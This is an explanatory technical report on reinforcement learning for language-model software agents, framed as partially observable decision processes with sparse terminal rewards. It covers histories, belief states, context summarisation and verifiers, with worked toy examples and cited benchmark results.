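# Sparse terminal rewards in partially observable agent tasks: histories, complete trajectories and return-to-go

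## Background: an agent, a hidden environment and a test at the end

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, a program that chooses actions, using numerical rewards that depend on the results of those actions. A reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step, and terminal if it comes only when the task ends. A task is partially observable if the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. Many of the tasks on which developers now train language models combine these features. The model works for dozens of turns on a computer it can observe only through the output of its commands, and an automatic check grades the result once, at the end. Researchers often model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical framework several decades older than language models.

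### One repair episode

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to fix bugs in Python projects. They wrote a short demonstration episode for the untrained model's prompt. In it, a user asks for a repair to a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The model responds with some reasoning and a single command, which creates a file, and the terminal prints a confirmation. A second command puts the script into the file and a third runs it. The output lists 4, 6, 8 and 9 among the primes, and the model infers that the loop testing for divisors stops one number too early. A fourth command corrects the line, and a fifth reruns the script, which now prints the correct primes, from 2 to 29. The sixth command, `submit`, takes no arguments and ends the episode.

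In training, each run is graded after the agent submits its work. Golubev and colleagues give an example of a real task from DeepChem, a machine-learning library for chemistry. A user had removed one row from a ten-row dataset and saved the result, but the library still reported ten rows. The user guessed that the fix was "probably a simple one", and the developers' repair added only one line. Besides the issue text, the task record contains a test that the model does not receive. The test builds a ten-row dataset, drops a row and checks that the library reports nine. It fails on the original code and passes on a correct repair. The test is run after submission, and the grade is 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. A procedure that grades finished runs in this way is called a verifier.

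The task format comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues' *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. They kept a problem only if at least one test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The median problem has 51 further tests, which check that existing features still work. The average issue text is 195 words long, while the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The developers' fix changes about 33 lines on average. A model that starts from the issue text has therefore seen almost none of the code and has to choose where to look. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys later benchmarks, which cover Java and other languages, issues that include images, and requests for new features.

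Golubev and colleagues measured their progress on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of these problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI has since stopped using it. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have appeared in models' training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. As in SWE-bench Verified, a submission to SWE-bench Pro must pass new tests without breaking existing functions. OpenAI later reported that pass rates on the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores from 2025 experiments are still useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

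### Markov decision processes and hidden states

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it can see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four items:

- a set of states of the world;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
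- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state.

The model has the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the board shows the whole state, so the result of a move does not depend on how the tiles reached their current positions.

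Often the agent cannot observe the state directly. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building, where many corridors look alike and sensor errors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. A POMDP keeps the four items of the MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation. The state still changes as it does in an MDP, but the agent receives only the observations. Åström (1965) gave an early general treatment in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Kaelbling and colleagues brought the theory from operations research into artificial intelligence.

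A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both changes the world and tells the agent something. For example, a robot that crashes at the end of a passage has moved and has also learned that the passage is a dead end. Similarly, running a program to see whether it works prints output and may also write files.

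A policy describes how an agent behaves. In an MDP, it assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. An agent in a POMDP has no access to the state, so its policy must depend on its past observations and actions. Unlike a list of steps, a policy also specifies what the agent will do after observations that may never occur. Kaelbling and colleagues adopted policies because a fixed list of actions rarely runs as expected in an uncertain world.

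### The formulation for software agents

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) defines the software case as a POMDP with seven elements, ⟨Z, A, Ω, W, O, ℛ, γ⟩, and builds the other concepts from them. The formulation follows Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The right-hand column below largely follows Golubev and colleagues' mapping for software repair.

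| Symbol | Name | In software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Z, with members z_t | environment states | files, source code and running processes, mostly out of the model's sight |
| A, with members a_t | actions | one output of the model: reasoning plus a command |
| Ω, with members o_t | observations | printed output, error messages and exit codes; o_0 contains the issue text |
| W | transition function | the effect of a command on the machine |
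| O | observation function | the link between the machine's state and the text that the model receives |
| ℛ | reward function | the test result on submission, and zero before that |
| γ | discount factor | a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay |
| s_t | history | everything the model has received and written so far |
| π | policy | the language model |
| T | number of actions | all commands in the episode, including `submit` |
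| s_T | complete trajectory | the full log of a finished episode |
| r_{T-1} | terminal reward | 1 if the submitted patch passes the tests, otherwise 0 |
| R_t | return-to-go | the terminal reward, discounted back to step t |

**The interaction.** At step t the environment is in a state z_t that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation o_t ~ O(o | z_t), where the sign ~ means "drawn at random from". Its own internal state is the history of observations and actions up to that point:

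s_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

The initial history s_0 contains only the first observation, o_0, and each turn adds one action and one observation. At each turn, the agent draws an action from its policy, a_t ~ π(a | s_t). The environment then moves to a new state z_{t+1} ~ W(z | z_t, a_t) and gives a reward r_t = ℛ(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1}).

W involves chance even though computers are mostly predictable. Zainullina and colleagues write that the same commands can lead to different states because of process scheduling, communication between processes, the current time and external systems.

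In Kaelbling and colleagues' definition, an observation depends on the last action and the state it led to, whereas in Zainullina and colleagues' definition it depends on the state alone. A terminal's output depends on the command, but the two definitions agree if the state z_{t+1} includes the last command's output. Kaelbling and colleagues similarly note that another variant can be converted into their own form by using a larger set of states.

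**The policy of a language model.** A language model writes an action as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Golubev and colleagues accordingly write the probability of an action as a product over its tokens:

π(a_t | s_t) = ∏_k π(a_{t,k} | s_t, a_{t,<k})

Here a_{t,k} is the k-th token of the action and a_{t,<k} the tokens before it. If the model gives the three tokens of an action probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the action has probability 0.36. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a later work on training agents for long tasks, uses the same product and adds that the environment changes only after the model has completed the action. The index t therefore counts turns, each consisting of one full model output and the environment's response.

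**The end of an episode.** Some of the environment states are terminal, and the episode stops when the environment enters one of them, z_T. The agent has then taken T actions, a_0 to a_{T-1}, and its history has become a complete trajectory:

s_T = (o_0, a_0, …, o_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, o_T)

In the prime-number demonstration, T is 6. Action a_0 creates the file, a_5 is the `submit` command, and s_6 is the whole log. A run can also stop because of a fault or a limit, for example when the log exceeds the model's context window.

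Zainullina and colleagues set the reward r_t to 0 for every t < T−1, and the last reward, r_{T-1}, is either 0 or 1. The last reward has the index T−1, although the terminal state has the index T, because the reward is given for the action that leads into that state. That action, a_{T-1}, is the submission, and its reward is the verifier's grade.

**The return-to-go.** In general, the return from step t is the sum of all rewards still to come, each discounted for its delay. Murphy writes it as

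r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T-t-1) r_{T-1}

With a sparse terminal reward every term except the last is zero, and what remains is the definition that Zainullina and colleagues use:

R_t = γ^(T-t-1) r_{T-1}

If a verifier had passed the prime-number repair, the return-to-go would be 1 at the `submit` command, γ at the command before it and γ⁵ at the start. In a failed run, it is zero at every step. The return-to-go depends only on the outcome and the number of steps left, so in a successful run, a command that located the bug and a pointless directory listing one step later have returns that differ only by a factor of γ.

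The goal is a high expected value of r_{T-1}, averaged over the tasks and over the chance events within each run. For a 0-or-1 reward, this is the success rate. Zainullina and colleagues illustrate why a high success rate is hard to achieve on long tasks. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability 0.8 and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes T decisions without error with probability 0.8^T, which is about 11% for ten decisions and 0.1% for thirty. Agents do repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are pessimistic. A zero reward also gives little information about what went wrong, because a failed run with one wrong decision out of thirty gets the same reward as a run with thirty wrong decisions.

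### Differences in terminology

Zainullina and colleagues call every s_t a trajectory, and call it a "complete" trajectory once it has reached a terminal state. Golubev and colleagues write h_t for the history and use "trajectory" only for finished episodes. In this report, a history is s_t at any step, and a complete trajectory is s_T.

The notation varies even more. Murphy's 2024 text uses z_t for the agent's internal state and w_t for the hidden state of the world. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, z is the success or failure of the whole run. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which also deals with language agents rewarded only at the end, uses an ordinary MDP in which the agent observes the current state s_t, so there is no hidden state. It notes that γ is typically 1 in this setting. Anyone comparing formulas from these works first has to check whether s_t means the environment or the agent's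 record of it.

### A bug with two possible causes

The definitions are easier to follow on an example small enough to work out by hand. A program has a bug with one of two causes, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The issue text is the same in both cases. The agent has four actions:

- *inspect*, which reveals the cause;
- *patch A*, which repairs the program if the cause is A;
- *patch B*, which repairs it if the cause is B;
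- *submit*, which ends the episode.

Applying a patch produces the message "file updated" whether or not the patch is correct. Each new patch replaces the previous one. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the submitted patch matches the cause and 0 otherwise.

In the notation above, the environment state z_t consists of the cause, the current patch, the last output and whether the agent has submitted. Only the cause is hidden from the agent. The choice of the cause is random, and every action after that has a deterministic effect.

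Suppose the agent immediately patches A and submits. Then T = 2, and the history before submission is (issue text, *patch A*, "file updated") whether the cause is A or B, so the agent cannot tell whether it has succeeded. The reward r_1 is 1 if the cause is A and 0 if it is B, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Suppose instead that the agent inspects first, applies the patch for the cause it finds, and submits, so T = 3. Under cause A, the complete trajectory is (issue text, *inspect*, "cause A", *patch A*, "file updated", *submit*, closing message). Under cause B, the entries for the cause and the patch change to match. In both cases, the rewards are r_0 = 0, r_1 = 0 and r_2 = 1, and the returns-to-go at the three steps are γ², γ and 1.

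| Policy | Reward if the cause is A | Reward if the cause is B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *patch A*, *submit* | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *patch B*, *submit* | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| *inspect*, *patch A* whatever the result, *submit* | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *inspect*, patch the cause found, *submit* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Guessing at random does not help an agent that skips the inspection. If it picks patch A with probability p and patch B otherwise, it succeeds with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is at most 0.6. Inspection does not help an agent that follows a fixed list of steps either, as the third row shows. To benefit, the agent must choose its patch based on what it observes. If it could see the environment state from the start, as in an MDP, it would choose the right patch at once and need only two actions. Because the state is hidden, it needs one extra turn to inspect. The *inspect* action raises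 the success rate from 60% to 100%, but its immediate reward is zero.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar example, the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent may also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. When the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening is better. In the version without a time limit, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other.

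The bug example is simpler than the tiger problem because inspection never misleads and uses only a turn. But the tiger problem gives the agent a reward or penalty at every step, so the agent immediately sees the penalty for listening and the result of opening a door. In the bug example, a wrong patch brings no penalty until submission.

### Other tasks with this shape

The same model, a POMDP with a sparse reward at the end of the episode, also applies to tasks other than software repair. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, uses it for four kinds of task, with episodes that last tens of steps. In one, an agent operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing, and sees only the image on the screen. In another, an agent moves objects in a simulated home, for instance putting all the apples in the fridge,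 and receives a text description of its immediate surroundings and what it is holding. The other two are calling tools and writing Python programs that must pass unit tests. In all four, the reward depends on whether the agent has completed the task.

Any terminal task fits the description if a script can check the machine's final state, as with configuring a server or converting data files. Searching the web to answer a question also fits if the agent reads a series of pages and gives one answer, which a grader compares with a known solution. The hidden state then includes all the pages the agent has not opened.

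A mathematics problem that a model answers in a single output also has a terminal reward, but it involves no interaction with an environment. Golubev and colleagues compare such problems to a bandit, the standard setup for a single choice followed by a reward. In this case T = 1, the history is the text of the problem, and the return-to-go R_0 equals the reward r_0.

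## The history as the agent's internal state

### Why the whole history is enough

The history s_t can stand in for the hidden state z_t because histories have the Markov property in every POMDP. Each history extends the one before it:

s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

All earlier histories are beginnings of s_t, so they contain nothing that s_t lacks. The probabilities of the next observation and reward therefore depend only on s_t and a_t. This turns any POMDP into an MDP whose states are histories. (If a limit on turns or tokens can end the run, the amount left belongs in the state too.)

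A single observation does not have this property. In the example of the bug with two possible causes, an agent that has just read "file updated" may have an expected reward of 1, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on whether it inspected first and which patch it applied.

The drawback is that the state grows at every turn. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trained coding agents with several methods, and the agents averaged between 142 and 180 tool calls per task.

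Histories also almost never recur. In a small MDP, a learning algorithm can visit a state many times and average what happened afterwards. A history cannot occur twice in one episode, and it occurs in two episodes only if the model and the machine repeat every token. For a language model, episodes often share s_0, the text of the task, but rarely share any later history. What the agent learns from one history must therefore carry over to similar ones. Some methods use a looser match. For example, *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares steps that share an observation.

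### Belief states

Much of a long history has no bearing on what the agent should do next. The classical theory of POMDPs replaces it with a belief state, the probability of each environment state given the history:

b_t(z) = P(z_t = z | s_t)

After each turn, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b_{t+1}(z') = O(o_{t+1} | z') · Σ_z W(z' | z, a_t) b_t(z) / P(o_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

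Suppose that *inspect* in the bug example now names the right cause only 80% of the time. The agent begins with a belief of 0.6 in cause A. A report of "A" has probability 0.8 if the cause is A and 0.2 if it is B, so the belief in A rises to

0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857

A report of "B" lowers the probability that the cause is A to 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273. An agent that inspects once and patches the reported cause succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 60% for one that does not inspect.

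The belief is easier to update as odds, which start at 3 to 2 in favor of A. If the errors are independent, each report of "A" multiplies the odds by 4 and each report of "B" divides them by 4. Two reports of "A" give odds of 24 to 1, a belief of 0.96. One report of each kind, in either order, returns the belief to 0.6. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of "A" and "B" reports, so many histories share the same belief. An agent that inspects until one report leads by two, which is also the best rule in the tiger problem, succeeds 94% of the time and needs about three inspections on average. If *inspect* runs a script that makes the same mistake every time, the errors are not independent and a second run adds no information.

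The belief is a Markov state. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021) point out in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP* that a POMDP becomes fully observable again once the agent treats its belief as the state, but that the space of beliefs is much larger than the space of environment states. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) note in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that updating the belief requires exact knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which a learning agent does not have. Nobody can write down W and O for a large codebase or list its possible states.

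### How well a language model tracks the hidden state

A language model has no component that stores b_t. According to Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, its belief is only implicit in its written reasoning and internal activations, and nobody can recover it precisely. They compare the model with an ideal reasoner that applies Bayes' rule, and they measure the distance from the truth by

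Ψ(b) = −log b(z*)

where z* is the true state. If the cause of the bug is A, a correct update after a report of "A" lowers Ψ from 0.51 to 0.15, using natural logarithms. A model that overlooked the report would stay at 0.51.

Zou and colleagues assume that the error in a model's belief updates grows at least in proportion to Ψ, the distance between its belief and the truth. It follows that beyond some threshold of Ψ, the model stops making progress on average. They call this region a belief trap, and an agent in it tends to ask redundant questions. They tested the assumption on one task with Qwen-2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and found that the errors rose with Ψ.

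Zou and colleagues also tested the idea in training, on five tasks that require an agent to ask questions to find a hidden answer. During training, they cut off a run once it showed signs of a trap, such as repeated questions. Final performance rose by up to 30 points, and the runs used up to 34% fewer tokens. They attribute the gain to better credit assignment. When a run starts usefully but has a long useless end, a single final reward can make training discourage the useful questions too. This is indirect evidence about beliefs, because repeated questions might do the same damage in a model with accurate beliefs.

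Ma and colleagues directly asked an agent to estimate its progress before choosing each action in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one run, the agent recorded a colour as selected when it was only an option on the page. Invented progress figures also lowered success, so some of the drop may come from putting any unreliable statement into the prompt.

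The results improved to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included example runs that the same model had annotated after seeing how they ended. With random annotations, the results were 57.8% and 45.3%, so accurate annotations helped by about two points. The models were evidently better at judging progress in hindsight than during the task.

### Agent states and sufficiency

Between the full history and the exact belief there are many other things an agent could remember. Sinha and Mahajan use the term agent state for any summary that the agent can update from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. They write Z_t for it and S_t for the hidden state, the reverse of the letters used here. With m_t for the agent state, the rule is

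m_{t+1} = φ(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

The full history is an agent state whose update function φ appends the latest turn. The belief and the last five turns are also agent states.

An agent that acts on m_t can do as well as one with the full history if m_t meets two conditions:

- m_t and a_t give the same expected reward as the full history and a_t;
- m_t and a_t give the same probabilities for m_{t+1} as the full history and a_t.

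Sinha and Mahajan call such a summary an information state; it is called a sufficient summary here. In the bug example with unreliable inspections, a sufficient summary consists of the current patch, the number of "A" reports minus the number of "B" reports, and whether the episode has ended, while the latest observation alone is not sufficient.

An MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but an agent with an insufficient summary of its history may do better by randomizing. Suppose the bug-fixing agent remembers only the latest observation. It cannot count reports, so its best deterministic policy is to patch whatever cause the first report names, which succeeds 80% of the time. It does slightly better if it patches A after any report of "A", but after a report of "B" patches B with probability 0.75 and otherwise inspects again. If the cause is A, it applies the right patch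 with probability 0.8 / 0.95 ≈ 0.842. If the cause is B, the probability is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.842 + 0.4 × 0.75 ≈ 80.5%, half a percentage point above the best deterministic policy, whereas an agent that can count reports reaches 94%.

An MDP also has an optimal policy that ignores the time, but an agent that sees only part of the state may do better by using the time. Sinha and Mahajan give the example of an agent moving along a row of cells. The right action depends on the cell, but the agent can distinguish only two kinds of cell. The right action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions can avoid every mistake and earn a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9. The best deterministic rule based on the current observation alone earns only about 4.

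A summary that is almost sufficient does limited damage. Let ε be the error in the expected reward and δ the error in the probabilities of the next summary, each averaged over time. Sinha and Mahajan show that the loss compared with the best history-based policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) · [ε + γδρ]

where ρ measures how much the estimated value varies between summaries. If γ is 0.99, the first factor is 200, so even a reward error of 0.001 per step allows a loss of 0.2. In long tasks, the bound is therefore too loose to certify any particular summary.

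A memory can be hard to learn to use even when good policies for it exist. Geiger and colleagues studied an agent that repeatedly pulls one of two levers without knowing which pays out more often. They compared a memory that the agent could rewrite freely with a window showing only its last m actions and rewards. Good policies exist for both, but when training began from random settings, the free memory gave very poor results and the window did significantly better. In the good policies for the window, the agent pulls the levers in patterns that encode older evidence, so the information outlasts the window.

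### Windows, summaries and missing reasoning

A language model's agent state is the text in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can read at once. Formulas often omit this limit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about Cursor's coding model, writes the policy as if every action depended on all previous actions and observations. But Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that Composer regularly replaces most of that record with a summary.

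The simplest agents keep their entire history. *ACM* (2026) uses such an agent as a baseline, and the run ends when the agent answers or reaches 128,000 tokens. Other agents use a sliding window, which drops the oldest turns. A window is generally insufficient, because at turn 100 the agent may need an error message from turn 3.

A third option is compaction, in which a model writes a summary and the agent continues from it. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) writes its own summaries and is instructed to cover the task and constraints, findings and decisions, changed files, test results, unresolved problems and next steps. The agent in *ECHO* (2026) keeps the latest three turns and up to eight earlier ones that it selects, instead of writing a free-form summary.

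Some systems keep the commands and outputs but delete the model's earlier reasoning. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would lose nothing by this, because the model produced that reasoning from the history alone and so added no evidence about the hidden state. A language model, however, may have to redo the reasoning, and the result may differ.

Summaries are not always sufficient, so an agent's success can depend on which model writes them. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompactionRL* by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changing only the summariser. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 49.0% with Qwen3-30B-A3B's and 55.5% with Qwen3.5-27B's. If a summary omits a file path or a failed command, even a capable agent can make mistakes in later steps.

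Cassano and Rush published a summary that shows what a model may keep. An early version of Composer spent 170 turns making the video game Doom run on a simulated processor, and during that work it summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary lists the goal, the files created, the errors already fixed and the paths to important files. It also records that the program still ended in an abort routine before drawing a frame, and includes suggestions for where to look next.

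### Training through a summary

An agent that will work from summaries can also train with them. Li and colleagues do so as follows:

1. The agent works on a task until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context window remain. The full window is 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model.
2. The training program adds a fixed instruction to the context, and the same model writes a summary.
3. The agent continues from a new context, which contains the system prompt, the summary and normally the last two turns in full.
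4. This can happen up to three times. The verifier then grades the finished run.
5. The program splits the run into segments of work and segments of summary. Every segment receives the final grade, and the program evaluates each token in the context that the model had when it wrote it.

The model learns to write summaries as it learns any other action, from the success or failure of the work that follows. Li and colleagues give no separate reward for a good summary because they doubt that hand-made criteria would identify the details an agent needs later.

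Giving the grade to every segment leaves open how much each token should count in training. If all segments counted equally, a run with three summaries, which has seven segments, would count seven times as much as a run with none. A token in a 500-token summary would also count twenty times as much as a token in a 10,000-token stretch of work. Li and colleagues therefore give every token the same weight.

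They also correct for the distance between a token and the end of the run. Their training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second model called a critic to predict the return. From the critic's errors it computes an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. The advantage determines how far training raises or lowers the token's probability. If the program handles each segment separately, the grade appears at the end of every segment, and early work looks closer to the outcome than it was. The correction is

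corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the segment

where N is the number of tokens that the model wrote in later segments, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of distant prediction errors. With γλ = 0.9999 and 5,000 later tokens, the factor is about 0.61. This is an approximation. An exact calculation would pass the critic's errors back from later segments to earlier ones, so the program could no longer process the segments in parallel.

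The table gives Li and colleagues' results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of difficult command-line tasks. In every row, the agent could summarise up to three times during the test. SUPO, a 2025 method, compares each run with other runs at the same task and gives all segments of the run the same advantage.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
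|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without summaries | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without equal token weights | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without the distance correction | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL without training on the summary text | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Repeated tests of the same model typically varied by one or two points, so the smaller differences mean little. The full method's lead over SUPO, almost five points on both benchmarks, is more convincing. The full method also did better than a model trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, which scored 64.0% and 22.1%. But the CompactionRL model's skill is partly specific to working with summaries. When it used the larger window without them, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 61.8%. Its developers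 have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

In Cursor's simpler approach, Cassano and Rush use the final reward for all tokens in the chain, so training encourages the summaries in successful runs and discourages those that lost important information. Compared with a carefully designed summary prompt thousands of tokens long, Composer's own summaries halved the loss in performance from compaction on Cursor's internal benchmark. They averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 with the long prompt. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training made the summaries longer and more detailed.

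Jiang and colleagues consider the final grade too noisy for judging a summary, because the summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. They add a more direct signal that requires no extra runs, based on the principle that the agent should act after a summary as it would have acted with the original context. For each token of the actions the model wrote after the summary, the training program calculates the probability the same model would have assigned with the original context in view. A large difference between these probabilities and those given the summary counts against the summary. The comparison also trains the later actions to resemble those the model would have taken with the original context.

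The tests used a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and a 32,000-token window. When trained on the final grade alone, the model scored 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. The added signal raised these scores to 62.8% and 51.1%. Training and testing with a 128,000-token window and no summaries gave 63.8% and 55.5%, so compaction still lowered the software score by about four points. Judging only the summaries raised the software score by one point but lowered the research score by 1.5. Both scores improved clearly only when training also adjusted the actions after the summary.

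Other methods change which turns receive credit or train without task results. In successful runs, ECHO assigns credit to the earlier turns that the agent chose to keep, according to *Self-Credit* (2026), which proposes its own turn-by-turn method. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a separate summariser with 2 billion parameters to help reconstruct masked parts of recorded runs. This needs no task results, but a summary that is good for reconstruction may also preserve details that don't affect success.

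### Whether the reward teaches the agent to remember

A final reward can train an agent's memory only if the reward depends on what the agent remembers. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) studied this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, using small neural networks in simple simulated worlds. In one world, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which steps failed. When the only reward was 1 for success, the five types of network with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes.

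The researchers then compared two additional rewards that the agent received about equally often. One rewarded progress along the path, and it raised a network called RetNet from 16% to 75% and a GRU, an older design, from 14% to 31%. The other rewarded returning to tiles the agent already knew, and no network did better than 7% with it. The two rewards also differed greatly in size, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that frequent rewards did not help by themselves.

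Equally sparse rewards can also differ in how directly they train the agent's memory. In another world, the agent has to look at an object near the start and, much later, choose a direction at a junction based on what it saw. Again, the only reward was for success. Three networks, the GRU, RetNet and an LSTM, performed no better than chance. Malegaonkar and colleagues then added a bonus for seeing new things, which encouraged the agents to look at the object, and success rose by 42 to 48 percentage points. On the invisible path, the same bonus raised RetNet's success by 40 points but that of the GRU and the LSTM by only three or four. Their explanation is that the reward at the junction directly trains the memory of the object once the agent has seen it, whereas the reward at the end of the path does not indicate which of many failed steps to remember.

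They call a reward structurally sparse if a machine with a few internal states can predict the expected return without keeping the history that the task requires. The reward from the final test in the bug example is not sparse in this sense, because the expected grade depends on whether the patch matches the inspection report. A reward for every command that ran without an error would be far more frequent, but it would not train the agent to remember the report.

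Access to the whole history does not remove the difficulty. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose memory covered the entire episode, up to 243 steps, on 60 grid-world tasks with a single reward at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on some of the complex tasks. The researchers also trained agents to predict a short description of their own situation, including their position, goal and what they were carrying. This improved results on every task of medium difficulty, although both versions did badly on the hardest ones. The simulator supplied most of the correct descriptions. Software repair has no comparable source of training data on what the agent has failed to notice about the code.

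## A reward paid once, by a verifier

### What makes a reward terminal

The terminal reward r_{T-1}, the verifier's grade of 0 or 1, resembles several other kinds of reward.

A delayed reward arrives some steps after the action that earned it. An episode can contain many delayed rewards, as in a game where a player scores points throughout but each point depends on moves made much earlier. A terminal reward is the extreme case, where the agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode.

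An agent may also earn a reward at every step but learn only the total. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car, where scoring a whole trip is much easier than scoring each action. The total arrives at the end, like a terminal reward, but it is a sum of rewards for individual steps, so a learner can work out those rewards by comparing many episodes. A pass-or-fail grade on a repair can't be broken down into a value for each command alone, because a correct patch is worth nothing if the agent overwrites it before submitting.

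A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts a score, usually after training on human judgments. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the replacement of this network by a programmatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key or a run of the tests. The line is not sharp, because some verifiers are themselves language models. (A critic that predicts the grade during a run is different again, since it has no say in what the grade will be.)

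### What the verifier examines

The formal reward r_t = ℛ(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1}) depends on one action and the environment states just before and after it. Whether a real verifier fits this formula depends on what it checks.

| What the verifier examines | Example | Does ℛ(z, a, z') fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The final environment state | Tests run on the submitted code | Yes |
| The transcript, s_T | A language model grades the log of the run | Only if the state includes the log |
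| The whole path of hidden states, z_0 to z_T | A rule that no customer record may go missing at any time, even briefly | Only if the state includes a record of the path |

Repository tests fit without adjustment because they run on the files that exist at the end, however the agent produced them. The other two kinds of verifier need information that the last two states may lack. Enlarging the state to carry the transcript, or a record of the relevant events, through to the end solves this problem.

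Zainullina and colleagues use the standard formulation, which writes the reward as ℛ(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1}), but they describe a verifier that "evaluates the entire trajectory upon episode completion". The two statements agree only if the final state z_T contains everything about the trajectory that the verifier uses. The mismatch does no harm in their experiments, because the tests need only the final code. It would matter if an agent's developers also cared how it reached the result.

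When an agent operates a computer through its screen, what a verifier can miss depends on the evidence it uses. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that hand-written scripts check the final state accurately, but that each task needs its own script and that scripts handle open-ended tasks badly. A language model that grades the screenshots needs no such script, but it may miss a changed setting, a background process or a file that never appeared on the screen.

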